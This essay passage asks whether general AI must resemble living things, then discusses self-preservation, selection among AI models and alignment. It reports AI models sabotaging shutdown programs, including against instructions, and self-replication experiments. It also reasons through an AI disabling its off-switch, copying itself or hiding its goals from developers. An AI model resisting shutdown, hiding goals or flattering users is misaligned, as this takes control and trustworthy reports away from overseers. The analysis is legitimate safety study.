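Heredity shows how much these constraints can matter. The human genome has about 3 billion pairs of letters, and each pair carries at most 2 bits, so the genome holds at most about 6 billion bits. Cannell estimated that the brain's synapses store 10¹⁵ bits, over 100,000 times as much. A child therefore has to learn most of what its parents knew, whereas a new copy of an AI model starts with everything in its file. Long childhoods and a lifelong ability to learn may partly be ways of coping with this limit on inheritance, which AI doesn't have.

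If more constraints leave fewer designs, as the contravariance principle holds, then removing constraints should leave more. Engineers who are free of some of evolution's constraints could therefore reach designs that evolution never could, even if they faced the same four demands. AI also has its own constraints, such as the need for designs that suit mass-producible chips and that companies can sell. These constraints also narrow the set of possible designs, but not necessarily towards those of living things.

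### One function, many mechanisms

Philosophers have argued since the 1960s about multiple realisability, the idea that very different mechanisms can have the same mental abilities. Hilary Putnam argued that a mammal and an octopus might both feel pain or hunger although their brains are very different, so these states can't be identical to one kind of brain state. If he was right about minds in general, we have no reason to expect every general intelligence to share one design.

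In 1999 William Bechtel and Jennifer Mundale objected that such examples rely on comparing minds in less detail than brains. An octopus's hunger and a person's count as the same state only if we ignore their differences, and if we ignored as much detail in the two brains, the brains might count as the same too. Lawrence Shapiro added that a difference in mechanism matters only if it affects how the function is carried out. A corkscrew with a lever and one with a pair of wings arguably open a bottle in different ways, but a steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same shape do not. Shapiro also suspected that few kinds of mechanism could support a humanlike mind.

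The number of designs therefore depends on how much detail counts. Every AGI has the same design at the loosest level of description, because it takes in information, learns and acts, but no two are identical in every detail. The strong claim is about an intermediate level, that of principles such as modularity and self-maintenance. At this level, a robot that repairs itself and one that visits a mechanic have different designs, because they stay in working order by different means.

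Neuroscientists ask similar questions about circuits. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (Paclet and Duprat, 2026) distinguishes redundancy, in which parts are interchangeable, from degeneracy, in which different parts have the same effect in some conditions but not in others. In 2004, researchers simulated 20 million versions of a circuit that controls part of a crustacean's stomach and found that versions with very different connection strengths could produce the same rhythm.

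Paclet and Duprat argue that counting such solutions doesn't show whether they are really different. To find out, researchers have to test them in conditions they were not selected for. In another crustacean stomach circuit, two versions that behaved alike in normal conditions responded differently to one disturbance but not to another. AI designs need the same kind of test, because two robots that normally do equally well may respond very differently when the network fails.

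### Two care robots

Suppose a company wants a robot to help an elderly person at home. The robot has to fetch things, hold a conversation, notice when something is wrong and learn the household's routines. One design runs everything on a computer in the robot's body. Another has a light body with a small computer for balance and reflexes, and relies on a large model in a data centre for the rest. The company updates that model from the experience of all its robots and repairs the bodies at a depot.

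In this example, both robots have a two-kilowatt-hour battery and motors that use 150 watts on average. The self-contained robot's on-board computer uses another 130 watts, and the light robot's small computer and radio use 15. These figures, like the others in the table, are only plausible assumptions.

| | Self-contained robot | Light robot with a remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Energy | 280 watts, or about 7 hours per charge | 165 watts, or about 12 hours per charge, plus perhaps 100 watts in the data centre |
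| Delay | About 0.02 seconds for a reflex, and longer for harder decisions but with no network delay | About 0.02 seconds for a reflex, but 0.35 for a simple decision by the remote model |
| Robustness | Keeps all its abilities if the connection fails | Loses most of its abilities for about 9 hours a year if the connection works 99.9 per cent of the time |
| Learning | Learns only from its own household | Learns from every household |

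The light robot moves much of its energy use to the data centre, which gives it five more hours away from the charger. Delay matters most in emergencies. A falling cup drops about 2 millimetres in 0.02 seconds and 60 centimetres in 0.35 seconds, so the light robot can't rely on the remote model for its reflexes.

The light robot has a large advantage in learning. If a certain kind of emergency happens once every ten years in each home, the self-contained robot may never encounter one, while a fleet of 10,000 light robots would encounter about 1,000 a year. But because the fleet shares a model, a bad update could make every robot fail in the same way on the same day.

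Neither robot is better in every respect. The self-contained one might be the obvious choice on a ship or in a remote village, while the light one probably would be in a city with good connections and a nearby depot. The company could also let the self-contained robot exchange what it has learned with the fleet while it charges overnight. It would still work independently during the day, but its battery would last no longer.

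An analogue computer that used only 10 watts would extend the self-contained robot's battery life to over 12 hours. But the robot could not exchange what it had learned as easily, and if a fire destroyed it, most of its knowledge of the household would be lost. This version would be the most like an animal, and it makes sense only if the extra hours are worth more than easy copying.

Neither design makes its own parts. A robot that did would have to carry tools and raw materials and spend energy on repairs, which in a city would have little advantage over going to the depot. Even with all four demands together, the company has no strong reason to add self-maintenance.

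Together, the light robots, data centre, depot and technicians take in energy, replace parts and learn, so they have some of life's organisation. A defender of the strong claim might therefore argue that they should count as one system. But the people in that system already maintain themselves, and by the same reasoning a railway with its own repair workshops would count too. Any machine looks lifelike if the people who look after it count as part of it, so the convergence claim would no longer be a prediction about how engineers will build an AGI.

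## Self-preservation, selection and the consequences for AI alignment

AI could acquire the drive of living things to persist, and perhaps to multiply, without being organised like them. A robot that depends on a depot for repairs isn't organised like an organism, for example, but it might still try to stop its owner from scrapping it. Writers have proposed three ways this could happen, each requiring different conditions.

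| Route | What it requires | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental convergence | A goal, an understanding that shutdown would prevent it, and a way to avoid shutdown | AI agents sometimes meet all of these during a task |
| Selection among competing systems | Variation, heredity, and variants that spread at different rates | AI models meet all three, but people do most of the selecting |
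| Substrate-needs convergence | Machinery that makes all its own parts without human help | No AI system comes close |

### Survival as a means to an end

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro imagined a robot built only to play chess. The robot can't win a game while it is off, so it has a reason to keep people from switching it off, even though it doesn't value survival for its own sake. Almost any other goal would give it the same reason. This tendency of agents with different final goals to seek the same means, such as survival and resources, is called instrumental convergence.

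Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that someone will switch a robot off before it finishes a job, and that disabling the switch would use up 2 per cent of the job's value. The robot can expect 98 per cent of the value if it disables the switch and 90 per cent if it doesn't. Its designers could make leaving the switch alone the better option by adding a penalty of more than 8 per cent of the job's value for touching it, but the robot might then look for another way to avoid shutdown, such as copying itself to a different computer.

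Some AI agents have resisted shutdown in tests. In 2025 Palisade Research, a California nonprofit, gave OpenAI's o3 model maths problems and warned it that the computer might shut down partway through. o3 sabotaged the shutdown program in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 when its instructions told it to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind then told o3 that the shutdown took priority over the problems, and it stopped resisting. Palisade later found that several other models, including Grok 4, sometimes interfered with the shutdown even when their instructions forbade it.

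o3's behaviour fits Omohundro's argument quite well. The model resisted when a shutdown would have kept it from finishing, and complied once compliance clearly came first. An animal's drive to live is different, because it doesn't go away on request.

Omohundro assumes an agent that pursues its goal consistently, and the main objection is that trained networks may not. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that in certain simplified environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep options open, which usually means staying switched on. But training doesn't produce perfect strategies, and developers don't choose goals at random. Kulveit and Hadshar likewise doubt that this tendency must extend to advanced AI. These are good reasons to doubt that self-preservation is inevitable, but they are less reassuring about agents that developers train to overcome obstacles on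 long tasks, because being shut down would also prevent an agent from finishing its task.

### Selection among competing systems

Selection could favour AIs that persist even if none of them aimed to survive. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI meets all three because companies adapt models to different jobs, reuse data and designs from old models in new ones, and copy whatever sells.

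Hendrycks compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one so embedded in a company's daily work that switching it off would be a nuisance. The second will tend to stay in use, whether or not it has any preference about being switched off. Hendrycks expects this selection to also favour AIs that deceive people and gather power, especially if AIs change quickly, come in many varieties and face intense competition.

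How far such a trait spreads depends on more than Lewontin's conditions. Hendrycks cites the Price equation, which describes how the average level of a trait changes from one generation to the next:

change in *z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) / *w̄* + E(*w* *d*) / *w̄*

Here *z* is how much of the trait an AI has, *w* is how many successors it leaves, and *d* is how much the trait changes between an AI and its successors. A bar marks an average, Cov is the covariance, and E is the average over all the AIs. The first term measures selection, and the second includes any corrections developers make.

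Suppose half of all AIs are hard to switch off, and that these leave 1.2 successors on average while the others leave 1. Selection alone would raise the share that are hard to switch off from 50 to 54.5 per cent in one generation, and to 86 per cent in ten. But if developers removed the trait from one in ten of the successors that would have inherited it, the share would fall to about 49 per cent in the first generation. If they removed it from one in five, the trait would eventually disappear.

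Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. Lewontin's conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting, so dog breeding meets them as well as evolution in the wild does. But Hendrycks's prediction that AI will be selfish relies on what blind selection tends to produce. Breeders have made many dogs meek and obedient by not letting aggressive ones reproduce. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction, and AI meets this test because people decide which models to train, release and withdraw.

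Exact copying also weakens natural selection. Evolution needs copying that is accurate but not perfect, and a million identical copies of a model provide no new variants. Boudry and Friederich note that most computer viruses multiply without any source of variation. New variants of AI come mainly from developers, who make large, deliberate changes and borrow ideas from competitors. Hendrycks is right that heredity requires only similarity between generations, but the more deliberate the changes are, the less the process resembles evolution in the wild.

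Human choice is only a partial safeguard, because people can select for traits they don't want. Breeders who liked flat-faced dogs also got dogs that struggle to breathe. In AI, users may reward a model for seeming useful or for telling them what they want to hear. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users too much. When the company replaced GPT-4o that August, so many users objected that it brought the model back for paying customers. This didn't require the model to have a drive to preserve itself, since its popularity was enough to keep it running. People still had the final say, and OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026.

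A clever AI might also hide its selfishness from the people doing the selecting. Boudry and Friederich answer that this explanation is nearly circular, because an AI would have to be selfish already to hide it. But instrumental convergence could give an AI with almost any goal a reason to hide it, since developers might otherwise change it. Selection would then favour the AIs that hid their goals best. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave instrumental convergence out of their paper, so they don't discuss how it might combine with selection.

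They do agree with Hendrycks that AIs could be very dangerous if they "went feral" and reproduced without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argued that we shouldn't expect this soon. Some AI models can already copy themselves. In 2024 researchers at Fudan University gave two openly available models the tools to operate a computer, and one made working copies of itself in 50 per cent of trials and the other in 90 per cent. But a feral population would also need a steady supply of computing power that nobody cut off, and a source of variation. Even then, intelligent AIs might plan their own changes, in which case their evolution wouldn't be blind.

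### Replicators in random programs

Blind selection can start inside a computer without anyone designing the first replicator. The experiment in *Computational Life* (Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024) began with 131,072 programs, each a string of 64 random bytes. The programming language had ten instructions, two of which copied a byte from one place to another. In each round, the computer paired programs at random, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves, without rewarding any program for what it did.

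In 40 per cent of 1,000 runs, programs that copied themselves over their partners became dominant within 16,000 rounds. This happened in only 3 of 1,000 runs that stopped after 128 rounds, so the replicators were rarely there from the start. Random mutations weren't necessary, since replicators also took over in about half of the runs that had no mutations and a fixed sequence of pairings.

Replicators also arose in a simulation of the Z80, a real processor. One family spread and formed several coexisting variants, until a family that copied itself more robustly replaced it. But none appeared in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, even after billions of executions. The shortest SUBLEQ replicator the team could write was 60 bytes, which may be too long to arise by chance.

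Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mostly because programs modified themselves and one another. Two years later, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), members of the same Google team, revised this conclusion in *BFF*. Their test could detect a single replicator, so they no longer had to wait for one to take over. They compared interacting programs with randomly generated ones.

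| How the programs arose | Average number tested before a replicator appeared |
|---|---|
| Programs ran in pairs and rewrote each other | 5,000,000 |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29,000,000 |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the number 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The number 64 helps because each program is 64 bytes long, so a copying instruction can use that number to point to the same place in the neighbouring program. With a suitable mix of bytes, replicators arose far faster by chance alone than through interaction. But they needed interaction to spread. When Knierim and colleagues limited how far programs could build longer strings out of copied pieces, replicators still appeared but didn't take over.

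These experiments show that something can multiply as if driven to, without a goal or any intelligence. This can happen only if the replicators are simple enough to arise by chance and their surroundings let them overwrite their neighbours. Today's AI meets neither condition, because a large model takes up hundreds of billions of bytes and operating systems normally stop one program from overwriting another. If an AI starts to spread copies of itself, it will much more likely be because it worked out how to or someone told it to.

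### Machinery that makes its own parts

The programs in these experiments did nothing to maintain the computer they ran on. Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen consider AI that would maintain its own hardware. Their thesis, substrate-needs convergence, is that such machinery would drift towards whatever sustains its own material. Ellen's *Deconfusing AI and evolution* sets out the argument roughly as follows.

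1. Hardware wears out, so an AI that could do without people would have to produce its own replacement parts.
2. The parts, and the code stored in them, would vary. Some variants would happen to affect the world in ways that kept them in existence or produced more of them.
3. These variants would accumulate, whatever goals the AI began with.
4. No control system could predict and correct all of their effects.
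5. The conditions that suit hardware would kill people, so humanity would die out.

*The convergent dynamic we missed* illustrates the last step with silicon, which melts only above 1,400°C, while finished chips run best at very low temperatures. People need surroundings near room temperature throughout their lives.

One reader objected that a single AI can't evolve, because evolution needs a population. Ellen replied that the AI's parts would be the population. This reply seems fair, since cells within one body evolve in cancer. But the argument doesn't apply to any AI in 2026, because none could run the mines, chemical plants and chip factories that its hardware comes from.

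Another reader proposed that copies of an AI could check one another's software using a checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, and shut down any copy that had changed. With a good 256-bit checksum, a random change would go unnoticed about once in 10⁷⁷ times. Ellen accepts that this works for accidental changes to single bits, but not for faults such as a network's false beliefs or the combined effects of many factories. An AI that keeps learning also has to change its own code, and comparing checksums wouldn't show whether it had learned something useful or harmful. The AI could keep its goals in a part that never changed, but nobody knows whether a neural network's goals can be separated from its knowledge.

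Ellen is right that these faults are hard to detect, but that doesn't mean selection would outpace correction. *Deconfusing AI and evolution* argues that anyone who denies that evolution would occur has to assume that not one of quadrillions of variants ever gains an advantage. Some evolution may well be unavoidable, but by the Price equation that isn't enough for step 3, because a variant with an advantage still disappears if corrections remove it faster than it spreads. The outcome depends on these two rates, and nobody has measured either because the machinery doesn't exist.

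The timescale is also uncertain. Landry estimates that extinction would take less than 500 years, while one critic thinks the effect might not be measurable before the sun dies. *Evolution is dumb and slow right* points out that code could cross the planet in seconds, whereas cells have to pass DNA to their neighbours. But a correction could travel just as fast. Ellen also cites the growth of energy use, which would make the Earth's surface hot enough to melt lead in under 400 years if it continued. That would be true of any civilisation whose energy use kept growing, so it is weak evidence about selection among machine parts.

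### Is AI already alive?

In *A New Form Of Life*, Haseltine (2026) defines life by reproduction, variation, selection and the use of energy from the environment, and concludes that AI is alive. Haseltine compares AI to a virus, which does nothing until it enters a cell and directs the cell to copy it. Haseltine rejects the objection that AI depends on hardware and electricity that people supply, arguing that all life depends on its surroundings, as viruses need cells and people need air and food.

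This is a reasonable reply about dependence, but the definition is too broad. Hendrycks uses web browsers as an example of evolution outside biology. Chrome spread, Internet Explorer died out, and Microsoft built Explorer's successor on the same technology as Chrome. Browsers meet Haseltine's four conditions about as well as AI models do, but hardly anyone thinks browsers are alive.

Haseltine also claims that AI is alive by any working definition that draws on biology. NASA's definition of life as a self-sustaining chemical system capable of Darwinian evolution is a counterexample. Even without the word "chemical", it would exclude AI, which doesn't sustain itself. The day before Haseltine's essay appeared, the biologist PZ Myers complained more generally, in Pharyngula's *Biology don’t care* (2026), that AI advocates were using evolutionary ideas in a "crude, mangled, ignorant way".

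The astrobiologist Sara Imari Walker argues in *AI Is Life* that technology is itself life, not a replacement for it. AI would then count as life because it descends from living things, not because it has converged on their organisation. *AI Will Seem to Be Alive*, in The New Atlantis, denies that the AI now in development will be a conscious person, but asks whether it might become complex enough to count as alive, and whether people could then treat it rightly or wrongly, as they can a forest or a horse.

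How we define "life" could matter for AI's moral status. Seth (2026) argues in *The Mythology Of Conscious AI* that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. The definition matters less for safety, just as biologists can develop vaccines without agreeing on whether viruses are alive.

### What convergence would mean for alignment

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend. If AI is converging on the organisation of living things, biology should help with alignment, but writers disagree about how.

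Cannell argues in *Brain Efficiency* that if physics makes AGI brain-like, it will resemble a human mind and need something like an upbringing. Neuroscience and psychology may then be more useful for safety than abstract philosophy and mathematics. Cannell also expects less danger of a sudden leap in ability. If the brain is already near the practical limit of efficiency, hardware will have little room to improve after AI matches it, whereas a brain a million times less efficient than the limit would leave room for a millionfold improvement. Slower hardware progress would give people more time to correct mistakes, though better algorithms could still shorten that time.

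However, an upbringing might not be enough. In the 1930s the psychologists Winthrop and Luella Kellogg raised a chimpanzee, Gua, alongside their baby son for nine months. Gua learned to obey many spoken requests but never spoke. A child's upbringing works partly because the child inherits human social instincts. A network could lack those instincts even if it learned the way the brain does. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, therefore wants researchers to find out how the brain produces them. Even this wouldn't guarantee safety, since some people with ordinary human brains have become tyrants.

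A less hopeful inference is that lifelike AIs would compete with people for energy, land and materials. Hendrycks compares them to an invasive species. If that is the danger, the most useful precautions are controlling who can copy AIs and testing them for self-preservation before release. Agüera y Arcas (2025), in *What is Intelligence?*, expects symbiosis instead, and suggests that human thinking could find a new role, as the ancestors of mitochondria did inside other cells. That comparison is only partly reassuring, because mitochondria can no longer live on their own.

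Evans and colleagues, who expect AI to advance through societies of agents, put more weight on institutions. They want to train each model and also set rules and checks for groups of agents, modelled on human organisations and markets. Hendrycks proposes a similar "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs join to restrain any one that seeks too much power. It would fail if one AI became stronger than all the others combined, or if the AIs colluded against people. It would also work badly if most members were copies of one model, because they might all miss the same fault.

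### If convergence fails

Without convergence, neuroscience would be a much less reliable guide to AI. A safety method that relied on models resembling the brain could stop working as they improved, just as the most accurate vision networks became worse at predicting brain activity. Researchers would have to study the goals and inner workings of each new kind of system directly. People's intuitions about other minds could also mislead them. A language model can write movingly about fear of death because it learned from people's writing, whether or not anything in it works to avoid shutdown.

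An AI with nothing like an animal's organisation could still try to preserve itself by resisting shutdown. Omohundro's argument applies to any capable agent with a suitable goal, however it is built, and Hendrycks's applies to any systems that vary and compete. Such an AI might also lack the limits that restrain animals, such as tiredness and the inability to copy themselves.

But developers would have more freedom to choose safe designs if many kinds of system could be generally intelligent. They could keep AI dependent on factories, power stations and technicians that people control, with little loss of ability. An AI could still try to manipulate the people it depended on, but it would need their cooperation for as long as it needed spare parts. If only lifelike systems could be generally intelligent, competition would push developers to let AI repair and reproduce itself, because an AI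 that couldn't would always be at a disadvantage.
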